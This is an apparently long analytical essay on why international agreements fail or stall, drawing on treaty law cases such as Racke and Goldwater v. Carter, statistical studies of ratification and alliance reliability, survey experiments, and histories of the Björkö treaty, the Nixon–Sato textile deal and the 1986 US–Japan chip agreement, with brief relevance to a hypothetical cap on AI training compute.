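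Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that article 62 might apply to a cap on the computing power used to train AI systems if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That would destroy much of the reason for the cap, but negotiators who have read such papers could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. The members' obligation to stay below a fixed amount of compute would also be unchanged, even if meeting it had become much more dangerous. Hungary's case suggests that a review clause would further weaken a plea under article 62, since it would show that the parties had expected change and provided for it. Members who want to be able to leave in that situation would need a withdrawal clause.

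### Why the plea succeeded over Yugoslavia

In 1980, the European Community and Yugoslavia signed a trade agreement that, as later amended, reduced customs duties on Yugoslav wine within a quota. On 11 November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and breaking apart, the Community suspended the agreement with immediate effect. Racke, a German company, had been importing wine from Kosovo, then part of Serbia. When it released the wine for sale in May 1992, customs officials demanded the full duty, and Racke sued.

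A German tax court upheld the demand for duty on wine imported after the suspension took effect. On appeal, the Federal Finance Court accepted that the war was a fundamental change. But it doubted that this justified the suspension, because the agreement was essentially economic and the Community could still charge a lower duty on wine. It referred the question to the Community's court in Luxembourg.

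In *A. Racke* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities agreed with Racke that customary law on changed circumstances bound the Community and that an importer could rely on it, but it upheld the suspension of trade preferences for Yugoslavia. The agreement was meant to promote broad cooperation and Yugoslavia's development, so the court considered peace and working institutions throughout the country an essential condition. The court also held that a state need not show that performance has become impossible to meet the second requirement for suspension. It saw no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up.

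The result differs from those in Iceland's and Hungary's cases partly because the facts were more extreme. The Community's treaty partner was disintegrating, while Iceland and Hungary each faced a functioning government that wanted its treaty carried out.

The judges in Luxembourg also considered only whether the Community's Council had made a "manifest" error in applying the rules, because the rules were complex and imprecise. In the other two cases, the International Court of Justice had decided for itself whether the conditions were met. If the Luxembourg judges had done the same, they would have found it much harder to dismiss the German court's doubt about the wine duties. They were also reviewing an institution of their own legal order, and the challenger was a wine importer rather than Yugoslavia. *Racke* is therefore weak evidence that a government could persuade an international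 court to excuse it from a treaty.

The Community could also have ended the agreement without relying on the doctrine of changed circumstances, because either side could terminate it on six months' notice. The Community moved to end it two weeks after the suspension. If it had relied on notice alone, the lower duties would have lasted until late May 1992 and covered the wine that Racke released about three weeks earlier, on 7 May.

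### A president who ended a treaty alone

A withdrawal clause settles whether a state may leave a treaty, but not who inside the country may make that decision. In December 1978, as he prepared to recognise the government in Beijing, President Carter gave Taiwan the one year's notice that the 1954 US-Taiwan defence treaty required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that a treaty made with the Senate's consent could not be ended without Congress's approval.

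A trial judge agreed with them, but an appeals court did not. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the US Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Powell thought the case came too early because Congress as a body had not yet opposed Carter. Only Justice Brennan would have ruled for the president on the substance, based on the president's power to recognise foreign governments.

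The Court thus never held that a president may end treaties alone, but Carter's notice still took effect. Powell's opinion leaves open what judges would do if Congress formally objected. The Senate's approval gives a foreign government good evidence that the United States will join a treaty, but much weaker evidence that it will stay in.

### Disputes that courts never hear

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. They could still agree to send a particular dispute there, but neither could be taken to the court over a broken AI agreement without its consent.

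Judges therefore see an unusual sample of failures. Disputes over boundaries, fishing zones and dams usually involve a definite act that a state can challenge, but there may be no such act when a ministry delays its regulations or leaves licence applications undecided. Governments can also leave an agreement without going to court, mainly through a withdrawal clause, and those with a strong claim of changed circumstances may get new terms without a lawsuit. The rulings are good evidence of what lawyers will accept as an excuse, but they can't show how often agreements fail or why.

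Non-binding accords fall outside treaty law, so neither side has a legal claim if the other fails to perform, and either can withdraw without invoking article 62. But officials may wrongly assume that a document is non-binding. In Qatar v. Bahrain (1994), the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by Bahrain's foreign minister were a binding agreement, although he said he had intended to sign only a political understanding. Ministers who do not want a document to be legally binding should say so in the text before they sign it.

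## Statistical studies and experiments on broken agreements

Some political scientists have collected hundreds or thousands of agreements and compared those that stalled or ended with those that lasted. They wanted a wider view than court rulings give, since most of these agreements never went to court. Other political scientists have run experiments in which voters or officials react to an invented case.

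Most of the statistical studies use survival analysis, a method from medical research on how long patients live. They use it to study how long agreements take to enter into force or how long they last. The main measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agreement enters into force, or ends, in a given month if it has not already done so. If 100 signed treaties are waiting for approval and five enter into force that month, the hazard rate is 5%. The method also includes treaties that are still waiting when the data end, which a simple average of waiting times would leave out.

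### How approval rules delay treaties

Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 countries signed between 1959 and 2007. In these treaties, each government promises to legally protect the other's investors. The treaties' terms are very similar, so differences in how long ratification was delayed probably come from the countries rather than the terms.

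Almost 80% of the treaties had entered into force by 2007, and more than 90% of those had done so within five years. One that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still not in force 47 years later. All 15 of Japan's treaties had taken effect, but Brazil had ratified none of the 14 it signed in the 1990s.

Haftel and Thompson measured the formal barriers by giving each country a score from zero to three. A country scored zero if its legislature had no say, one if it needed a simple majority in one chamber, two if it needed simple majorities in two chambers, and three if it needed a supermajority, as the United States does. They then gave each treaty the score of its stricter partner. A score one standard deviation above the average cut the rate at which pending treaties took effect by more than 25%. The model predicts that almost all treaties take effect within five years when neither country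 needs a legislative vote, but only about half do when the stricter partner needs majorities in two chambers.

Wider political constraints on the leader, such as courts and regional governments, also slowed treaties, though the size of this effect is unclear. Haftel and Thompson estimate it at about 8% for one standard deviation. However, their chart shows the share of treaties in force after five years falling from about 50% under loose constraints to 25% under tight ones, a difference of two standard deviations in constraints. Slowing treaties by 8% twice would lower the share only from 50% to about 44%. Their model lets some effects change over time, which may explain part of the gap, but the 8% figure is safer to rely on.

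Other features of the two countries made approval quicker:

- A good record of bringing earlier investment treaties into force shortened the wait by about 12% for one standard deviation.
- Military allies had a hazard 11% higher than other pairs.
- Democracies were slightly faster once the model allowed for their legislative hurdles, by about 5% for one standard deviation.

Haftel and Thompson interpret these results to mean that negotiators avoid deals they expect to fail at home or abroad, so delays come mostly from obstacles they did not foresee. American officials told them in interviews that they open investment talks only when they expect ratification. The US Senate quickly approved a treaty signed with Russia in 1992, but it stalled in the Russian parliament, where the oil lobby opposed it. A State Department official complained of "unspecified concerns" there that were "impossible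 to anticipate". This fits the models in which a leader signs without knowing what the legislature will accept.

The main weakness is that no central record shows when each partner ratified. Haftel and Thompson know only when a treaty took effect, so they have to assume that the country with the stricter procedure caused the delay. Signers are also not always disappointed when a treaty goes unratified. Brazil's leaders signed theirs partly to move the domestic debate in favour of foreign investment. But Haftel and Thompson warned in *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification* that the backlog of some 600 unratified treaties could make governments slower to ratify and less willing to sign new ones.

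### Treaties that stall despite having the votes

Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* uses data that start in 1967 to examine 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the country eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352. So about 30 treaties never reached the Senate, and perhaps 55 more stopped there.

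Some unratified treaties had plenty of support. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate in 1994, and every later president in the period listed it as a priority. At times more than two-thirds of senators favoured it, yet the Senate never approved it. The tobacco control convention didn't reach the Senate. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter asking President Bush to send it there, but six years into his own presidency he had not sent it either.

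Kelley and Pevehouse explain this by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a politician could do with the same time. A few determined opponents can use up days of debate even if they lack the votes to defeat a treaty. Senate leaders would rather give those days to domestic bills that voters notice. In 2009 Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, complained that for this reason leaders of both parties were reluctant to force votes on treaties.

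The data support the theory's odd prediction that presidents take longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party holds more seats in Congress. This is presumably because they have a better chance of passing domestic laws and don't want to waste it. Once a treaty reached the Senate, approval took about 40% longer if Congress also had to pass legislation to implement it, and that delay grew with the size of the president's party. The Senate also approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when little domestic legislation passes, compared with 4.2 in years without a national election.

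Kelley and Pevehouse estimate that these effects can change a treaty's wait by years. If the president's party goes from 35% to 50% of the seats, for example, the median wait before a treaty goes to the Senate grows by nearly three years. But they calculated this for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, and Republican presidents sent treaties more slowly than Democrats did. The gap is modest in the raw data, where presidents sent about 16% of waiting treaties per year when their party had a majority and 20% when it did not. Kelley and Pevehouse also did not measure how much time a treaty would have taken. They inferred it from seats and the election calendar, and presidents with large majorities may have had other reasons for delay.

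Win-set models don't account for treaties that have enough votes but stall because nobody who controls the legislative schedule wants to spend a week on them.

### Whether a Senate vote makes agreements last

A hard approval process might at least produce agreements that last longer. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested this on 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the US government's running list, from 1982 to 2012. An agreement counted as ended when it dropped off the list. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after accounting for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

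Nyarko's explanation is that a president uses up political capital to get a treaty through the Senate, and will do so only for a promise the government means to keep, so the partner can trust it more. In a short summary, Nyarko compares the treaty to a "pinky promise" and argues that abolishing it would deprive presidents of a way to show how serious they are.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that many agreements leave the list because they were written with an end date. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States made four agreements to sell surplus farm goods to Taiwan, each replacing the last with new products and quantities. Nyarko's method would count these expiries as failures, although the trade continued throughout. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also had a fixed term, because Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas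 while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept a short agreement with renegotiation at the end. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

Koremenos had a separate random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and signed between 1925 and 2004. The United States took part in 76 of them. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices, and to have an end date. Koremenos also pointed out that a permanent treaty may last because it requires little of its members, citing the convention against racial discrimination as an example.

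This objection is serious, but it does not overturn the result. Koremenos showed in a small sample that executive agreements are more likely to have end dates. Measuring how much of the difference in survival those end dates explain would require adding the intended length of each agreement to Nyarko's nearly 8,000 cases. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that treaties stay on the list longer than executive agreements, and that an unknown part of the difference is by design.

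### Changed circumstances in military alliances

Alliances test agreements harder than expiry dates do, because war forces an ally to act or break its word. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky concluded that allies had fought beside their partners in only about a quarter of cases. Later work, recounted in *Previous commitments & future promises*, found that most states honour their alliances when called upon. Much of the change came from checking what each treaty promised. A state that promised only to consult its ally can stay out of a war without breaking its promise, and so can a state that promised help only against a different enemy.

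In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds analysed alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944. States kept their commitments about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to break them if their power or political institutions had changed substantially since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their commitments more often than other states, which Leeds attributed to their having less to lose by doing so.

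A government planning an attack prefers a target whose allies look unreliable, so the strongest alliances may never face a test in war. The true reliability rate could therefore be higher than three-quarters.

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied alliances that a member abandoned or renegotiated early, so their analysis did not depend on wars. Their 2007 version, which covered two-country alliances, found that early endings were more likely after a member's power or political institutions changed, or after a member formed a new alliance with an outsider. In two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001, leaders whose base of social support differed from their predecessor's were more likely to end an alliance early in non-democracies, but not in democracies.

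These studies are the best statistical evidence that changed circumstances end agreements, whether or not judges accept the change as an excuse. They can't separate the effects of different changes very well, because a revolution, for example, alters a country's institutions, power and choice of allies within a few months. Democracies may also look reliable partly because they promise less. Between 1815 and 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely than others to require only consultation, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when a member had to fight.

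### Exits and notice periods

Governments can leave most agreements openly, and they do so more often than lawyers once assumed. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. The count alone is a poor measure of risk, because most of those agreements had many members for many years. It also includes routine withdrawals, such as leaving an old labour convention to join its replacement.

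In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied the terms for leaving international agreements. Finke proposes a four-month notice period for a limit on AI training, which would be at only the 28th percentile among the 86 agreements whose notice periods they analysed. Most negotiators therefore gave their partners more time to adjust or to persuade the leaver to stay. The clauses don't show whether the extra months changed anyone's mind.

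In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organisations and found about 200 departures since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, when other states had left, and when the organisation had fewer democratic members. Nationalist governments were not the main cause, despite the attention they had received after Britain's vote to leave the European Union.

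Two hundred exits is a small number for so many organisations over seven decades, so a few unusual years could shift the estimates. Formal exit is also a late sign of trouble, because a government that stops paying its dues or ignores the rules still counts as a member until it gives formal notice of withdrawal.

### Whether agreements in force change behaviour

A treaty may achieve little even if every country ratifies it and none leaves. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

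Hoffman and colleagues also compared design features, such as monitoring arrangements and enforcement mechanisms. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators could choose that showed any potential to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. This supports the importance of counterparty enforcement, but few treaties contain strong enforcement, so the comparison rests on a small group. Governments also probably accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so the apparent effect of penalties may actually come from that intention.

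Investment treaties offer a cleaner comparison between signing an agreement and bringing it into force. Haftel and Thompson cite evidence that treaties that had only been signed had little or no effect on foreign investment, while treaties in force increased it. Companies have a reason to wait, because they can bring a claim against the host government only after both countries have ratified.

### Deals that never enter the data

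All these datasets begin with agreements that governments chose to sign. States mostly sign agreements they expect to keep, and talks that collapse early often leave no public record. This selection effect can make agreements in general look safer than a particular new one would be.

Suppose governments consider 100 possible deals. Fifty are easy and would fail 10% of the time if signed. The other 50 are hard and would fail 60% of the time. Negotiators foresee most of the trouble and give up on 40 of the hard deals.

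| | Easy deals | Hard deals | All deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Abandoned before signing | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Signed | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Failed after signing | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Failure rate among signed deals | 10% | 60% | 18% |

A researcher who counts signed deals finds that 18% fail. If a crisis pushes leaders to sign a hard deal they would normally have dropped, that deal has a 60% chance of failing.

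Selection also distorts comparisons. If a president takes 50 easy deals to the Senate and makes ten hard ones by executive agreement, treaties could fail 10% of the time and executive agreements 60%, even though the Senate's vote made no difference to any of them. Something like this could explain Nyarko's result. The result would still be useful to a foreign government, which wants to know which promises will last and may not care why. But in that case, sending a shaky deal to the Senate would not make it more likely to last.

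Researchers can partly correct for selection in several ways. Haftel and Thompson included the economic and political conditions that lead countries to sign investment treaties, and got similar results from a second model that estimated signing and entry into force together. They add that selection is less of a problem for them than for researchers who study compliance, because they examine only what happens between signature and entry into force. This is a fair defence of their estimates, but it does not help someone who wants to apply them to a kind of agreement that governments have so far avoided signing.

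There is no official list of treaties that the United States signed but the president never sent to the Senate, so Kelley and Pevehouse assembled one from several databases and checked it with the State Department. Non-binding agreements are even harder to count. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. A dataset of binding texts therefore covers a shrinking share of what governments promise one another.

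The bias can also make agreements look riskier. Haftel and Thompson note that leaders sometimes sign a multilateral treaty with no intention of ratifying it, because they get credit for the signature and expect enough other countries to hold back. Such treaties raise the apparent failure rate even though no one tried to make them work. Fearon argues that the hardest enforcement problems prevent serious talks altogether, which would make agreements look safer. No one knows which effect is larger.

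### Experiments on voters and officials

An experiment avoids selection by deciding at random who sees which version of a case. The price is that the case is imaginary.

Michael Tomz, in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), asked American adults about a country that sent troops to seize its neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that he had threatened force and then done nothing. The outcome abroad was the same, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, and it gives leaders a reason to keep their word.

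However, a threat made during an invasion is quite different from a signed agreement. Tomz's respondents also knew for certain that the president had broken his word. A real government can say that it is still complying or that the other side broke the deal first. Many voters will never hear about it at all.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), let the president give a reason for backing down. Respondents penalized him much less when he said that new information had changed his mind. His party made little difference. The respondents were far more willing to accept changed circumstances as an excuse than were the judges who heard the cases of Iceland and Hungary. That is sensible when the new information is real, but the respondents could not check it, so a president who simply regretted a promise could use the same excuse.

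Voters seldom decide the fate of a treaty, so Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues recruited people closer to the decision. Their *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014) reports experiments with 92 members of the US policy elite and 509 university students. The participants played games that measured their patience and their skill at predicting what others would do, then judged proposed trade agreements. They were more willing to ratify an agreement that included enforcement, but their skill at predicting others had about twice as large an effect on their support as enforcement did.

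This result suggests that penalties may not deter people from approving an agreement, but a study of 92 Americans judging a hypothetical trade deal is weak evidence of how a defence ministry or a foreign parliament would act. The participants also answered only for themselves, whereas an official has to consider a minister, a budget and colleagues, and may block an agreement that he or she would personally support.

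Rachel Myrick's *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022) found that British adults prompted to think about political polarisation in the United States viewed the relationship between the two countries more negatively. Their long-term expectations suffered more than their confidence in immediate security cooperation. This would make sense if people expect the current president to keep a promise but doubt that the next one will. But Myrick measured public opinion in one very close ally, and foreign ministries may have recognised the risk long before her survey.

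### Where the evidence meets and what it misses

Leeds's statistical work found that states broke alliances more often after their power or institutions had changed, and Levendusky and Horowitz's experiments found that voters forgive a leader who points to new information. Together, these findings suggest that a change in conditions gives a government a reason to leave an agreement and makes leaving less politically damaging. Statistical and experimental research also agree, more loosely, on enforcement. Hoffman and colleagues linked it to better results, and the policy elites in Hafner-Burton's experiments were more willing to ratify agreements that had it.

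Some studies also suggest that partners notice trouble in each other's domestic politics. Myrick's respondents gave the United States lower ratings because of its polarisation. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they hesitate to open investment talks with countries that might not follow through.

Neither kind of research shows when officials block a deal from inside the government. Haftel and Thompson's measures of political constraint cover legislatures, courts and regional governments, but if a trade ministry stalls an agreement, their data show only extra months of waiting. Kelley and Pevehouse know that about 30 treaties never reached the Senate, but not how many of these a department had quietly opposed. If an agency ignores an agreement after it takes effect, the agreement stays in *Treaties in Force* and counts as surviving in Nyarko's analysis.

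Experiments miss this kind of obstruction for a different reason. Respondents read stories about a president who keeps or breaks a promise, not about a licensing office that fails to answer a letter. A researcher could write such a story, but respondents would then know about the obstruction, which officials in real cases have strong reasons to hide. Most of the evidence for it is in cabinet minutes, diplomatic cables and memoirs.

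## Three agreements that ministries refused or could not enforce

Historians who work from such papers can show which official objected, when he did so and how he blocked the agreement. They can also compare what a leader told his own staff with what he told the other government, which is the best available test of whether he couldn't keep a promise or no longer wanted to.

Governments tend to release their records of these agreements late. Russia's revolutionary government published the Tsar's telegrams to the Kaiser in 1917, twelve years after the two men signed an alliance. Japan released files on its textile dispute with the United States in 2011 and 2014, some forty years after the dispute ended. Until then, historians relied heavily on memoirs, whose writers often had reason to blame someone else.

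These three well-documented cases help show how officials obstruct an agreement and what gets its implementation restarted, but they cannot show how often agreements fail. Two of them involve the same pair of countries, and historians write about disputes that became famous, seldom about a ministry that complained and then issued the regulations.

### The Kaiser and the Tsar at Björkö

In the summer of 1905 Russia was losing a war against Japan. Russia's 1894 alliance with France meant that Germany might have to fight on two fronts, and Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to end that danger. At four days' notice he arranged to meet his cousin, Tsar Nicholas II, off the coast of Finland, and on 24 July they signed a defensive alliance at Björkö. According to McLean (2009), it would have neutralised the French alliance and opened the way to a wider continental league. Three days later the Kaiser wrote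 to the Tsar that the date was "a cornerstone in European politics".

Each monarch promised to help the other against an attack, but only in Europe. *This month* (2011), a history blog, reproduces two further articles. Under the first, the alliance would take effect when Russia made peace with Japan, and either side could leave on a year's notice. Under the second, Russia would tell France about the alliance only after it had taken effect, and would then invite France to join. The Tsar's naval minister countersigned the text. His foreign minister, Count Vladimir Lamsdorf, was not there, and nobody had consulted him.

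The Kaiser had not consulted his own government either. Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor, refused to sign because the Kaiser had himself added the clause limiting the treaty to Europe. Bülow wanted Russian help against Britain, and Russia could help most by threatening British India, but the new wording did not require this. The Kaiser answered that fighting there would draw Germany into a futile war and endanger its position in Europe. When Bülow threatened to resign, the Kaiser wrote that he would not survive the news and asked Bülow to think of the Empress and their children. Bülow then offered a compromise, but the Russians rejected the treaty before the Germans had settled their quarrel.

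In Russia, ministers objected to the treaty's substance. The encyclopedia article *Treaty of Björkö* recounts that Lamsdorf told the Tsar he could not make the same promise to two governments with opposing interests. Lamsdorf and Sergei Witte, who had negotiated the peace with Japan, insisted that the treaty should not take effect until France had approved and signed it. This condition reversed the order of the treaty's steps, and it was enough to stop the treaty without the ministers asking the Tsar to renounce it. France had lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and was in the middle of a dispute with it over Morocco, so it would not join.

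Under its terms, the Tsar's alliance treaty with the Kaiser should have taken effect when Russia and Japan made peace in September 1905, but the Tsar had given way to ministers who opposed it. The Kaiser reproached him: "What is signed, is signed!" Neither government acted on the alliance, and it lapsed.

Lamsdorf and Witte had no legal veto, because the Tsar was an autocrat and the treaty had no provision for ratification. His signature would have bound Russia under the reasoning that the International Court of Justice later applied to Nigeria's head of state. He could have dismissed Lamsdorf and kept the treaty, so he may simply have changed his mind.

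The timing makes that less likely to be the full explanation. The Tsar already knew about the French alliance in July, and he changed course only after two ministers told him that the promises conflicted. The end of the war reduced his need for a German ally, but the treaty he had signed was meant to take effect when peace came. The ministers probably changed his mind, and if so, it is hard to tell a bureaucratic veto from a leader's second thoughts, even with the letters to read.

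### Okinawa and the textile promise

During his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon promised fellow Republicans in Congress that he would extend existing limits on the cotton trade to wool, man-made fibres and blends, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Japan was a major exporter of these goods. Its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from Okinawa, which it had occupied since 1945, and then return the island to Japan.

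In September 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, began meeting Kei Wakaizumi, an academic whom Prime Minister Sato used as a private envoy. Kissinger gave him the Commerce Department's proposals for limiting textile exports, and Wakaizumi indicated that Sato would accept them if the United States returned Okinawa free of nuclear weapons. According to Schaller's *The Nixon 'Shocks' and U.S.–Japan Strategic Relations*, the bargain was weak because Sato had consulted neither the textile makers nor the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), and he needed both to carry it out. He kept it secret from them because he feared being accused of selling out the industry to recover Okinawa.

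Two days before Sato reached Washington in November, Wakaizumi telephoned Kissinger to say that the prime minister could not announce the limits there. Sato still meant to carry them out, but he wanted them to seem to come from other talks, and the Americans agreed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*, the United States would call an international meeting under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade rules at the time. Japan would give its "utmost assistance", and the other countries would not learn that the two governments already had an understanding.

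At the summit, Nixon handed Sato a one-page list of demands marked top secret. It is still uncertain how Sato replied. One American official remembered a vague answer, roughly that he would do his best to solve the problem. Kissinger recalled that Sato took full responsibility and vowed to keep his word. The public communiqué did not mention textiles, and a Japanese official was relieved at the omission, according to a British diplomat's letter in the FCO's *Long-term policy on International trade in textiles* (1969). In December, after the Okinawa announcement, Sato's party and its allies won 303 of 486 seats in an election.

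Nothing then happened on textiles. MITI was willing to discuss limits only on products whose imports had demonstrably hurt American firms, while Washington wanted limits on nearly all textiles. Japan's textile industry opposed broad limits, and officials who had never heard of the promise had no reason to help keep it. Because the promise was secret, Sato also could not use his best argument, that Okinawa's return depended on a deal.

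Sato raised the matter himself when he met Nixon in October 1970. Nixon replied that they had settled it the year before and that Japan only had to carry it out. Sato apologised and promised to act at once. That December an American official worried that the administration was losing its main source of pressure, the prospect of import quotas from Congress. In a covering note to the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, he warned that this could make it even harder for Nixon to keep his own commitment at home.

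On 8 March 1971, Japanese manufacturers announced their own voluntary three-year limit, which they had worked out with Wilbur Mills, a powerful Democrat in the House of Representatives. Sato's government welcomed it. Nixon considered the plan too lax and resented the credit Mills received. He wrote to Sato on 12 March that he would end the talks and ask Congress for legislation, according to The Japan Times' *Nixon blamed Prime Minister Sato for textile talks breakdown in '71* (2014).

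In July, Sato put Kakuei Tanaka in charge of MITI. On 15 August, Nixon imposed a 10% surcharge on imports and declared a national emergency. *The Textile Wrangle* (Destler, Fukui and Sato, 1979), the main scholarly study of the dispute, notes that the declaration's wording seemed to prepare for the use of the Trading with the Enemy Act. That act gave a president power over foreign trade during an emergency, so Nixon could use it to impose quotas without waiting for Congress.

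In September Nixon told Japan's foreign minister that 15 October was the latest he could wait for an agreement. When the minister asked what would happen on that date, Nixon replied that he could not say, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In private he was less sure, telling his advisers on 8 October that using the act "would be very bad" but that they had to maintain the threat. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting also quotes him on the 1969 summit: "All we got was a promise. Never again."

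Tanaka and the American negotiator initialled an agreement in Tokyo by the deadline. Time described the new limits on Japanese sales as severe.

Sato may have changed his mind once the election was over and used MITI's opposition as an excuse. That would be a simpler explanation than involuntary defection, which is what the case looks like. He had what he wanted from the summit before he had to deliver anything, and his vague answer let him decide later whether he had promised at all.

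His private conduct is evidence against this. The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011) describes a document of 5 March 1970 in which Sato told a diplomat in Washington to seek a secret meeting with Kissinger and find "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes". Neither the Americans nor the voters would see that order, so a leader who had decided to break his promise had no need to send it. Sato also needed American goodwill, because Okinawa did not return to Japanese rule until May 1972.

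Sato was probably willing to deliver if he could avoid a public fight with MITI and the industry. He could not avoid one, and for almost two years he did not take it on. Tanaka then settled the matter in about three months, but by then MITI and the industry faced quotas if they refused, so his success doesn't prove that Sato could have done the same in 1970. In Putnam's terms, the threat of quotas enlarged Japan's win-set by making no deal worse for the people whose approval Sato needed.

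The Americans had to find that threat outside the original bargain. Toyoda and Gabe, in *The Precarious Linkage between Trade and Security*, found that US officials considered not signing the Okinawa agreement, but Nixon and others feared that a trade quarrel would damage the alliance. Toyoda and Gabe conclude that deals linking such different subjects are hard to make work, because neither side wants to use the more important half as leverage and the other country's domestic politics can still undo the result.

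MITI kept its power to refuse. In December 1971 it and Japan's agriculture ministry blocked further trade concessions, according to the U.S. State Department.

### The chip agreement of 1986

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms dominated the market for DRAMs, the memory chips used in computers. American chip makers accused the Japanese of dumping, or selling abroad below fair value, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes how four legal cases, one on access to Japan's market and three on dumping, built up pressure for a settlement. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, and the US trade representative reached one on 30 July 1986, a day before the deadline, and the two governments signed it on 2 September.

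MITI had negotiated this agreement itself. The agreement required private companies to raise their prices and buy more from foreigners, but MITI had limited means of making them do either. American negotiators gave little thought to how Japan would carry out the agreement.

Japan's obligations varied by market:

- In the United States, Japan would take "appropriate actions" to stop its firms from selling below company-specific prices, which the US Commerce Department calculated each quarter.
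- In other countries, Japan would "monitor, as appropriate" its firms' costs and export prices. The text did not say what it would do if it found dumping.
- In Japan, the government would urge firms to buy more foreign chips.

A secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), added a market-share figure to the agreement. In it, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, considered that this "can be realized" and welcomed it. According to the letter, the result would also depend on competition, sales efforts and buyers, as well as on both governments. The Los Angeles Times (1986) had reported in August that such a letter was likely, and that the settlement fell well short of the firm, enforceable commitments American officials had hoped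 for.

Keeping the letter secret helped neither side for long. American officials treated the 20% target as a commitment but could not publish the letter, and Japan denied having made any such commitment. Because the US trade representative's office had withheld the letter even from other American agencies, those agencies were suspicious when missing the target later became a ground for sanctions.

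MITI began by meeting with chip makers and exporters, asking them to stop dumping, and repeating the request if they ignored it. It also published demand forecasts so that firms would adjust their output. None of this was binding, and firms faced no legal penalty for the export prices they charged. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of a panel that later examined the scheme, records that they could face a fine or up to six months in prison for not reporting those prices.

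MITI did have one indirect source of power, because it issued the licences that chip exporters needed under a Western system meant to keep advanced technology from communist countries. In January 1987 it lowered the value above which shipments needed a licence from one million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took months. MITI blamed the workload and incomplete forms, but Irwin observes that delays could "unexpectedly arise" for firms that did not cooperate.

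Several firms carried on regardless. The Japanese subsidiary of the American company Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative. Prices outside the United States stayed so low that smugglers bought chips in Asia and drove them over the border from Canada or Mexico. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip made the trip very profitable. According to US figures that Canada quoted to the GATT panel, Japanese DRAMs sold in other markets for an average of 59.4% of fair value at the end of February 1987.

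On 17 April 1987, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on Japanese computers, televisions and power tools worth $300 million a year. His officials attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. They chose products made by the main chip companies, among them NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi. Those companies then began to follow MITI's instructions more closely. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased, since the tariffs gave the firms a reason to listen to them. By November the administration judged that Japan was complying on dumping and removed that part of the tariffs.

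European buyers were paying more for chips under an agreement they had no part in, and the European Economic Community complained to GATT. Japan answered that its requests were voluntary and that firms had limited their exports in their own interest. The GATT panel had to decide when an informal request counts as a government restriction. It asked whether firms had enough incentive to comply, and whether the scheme depended essentially on government action.

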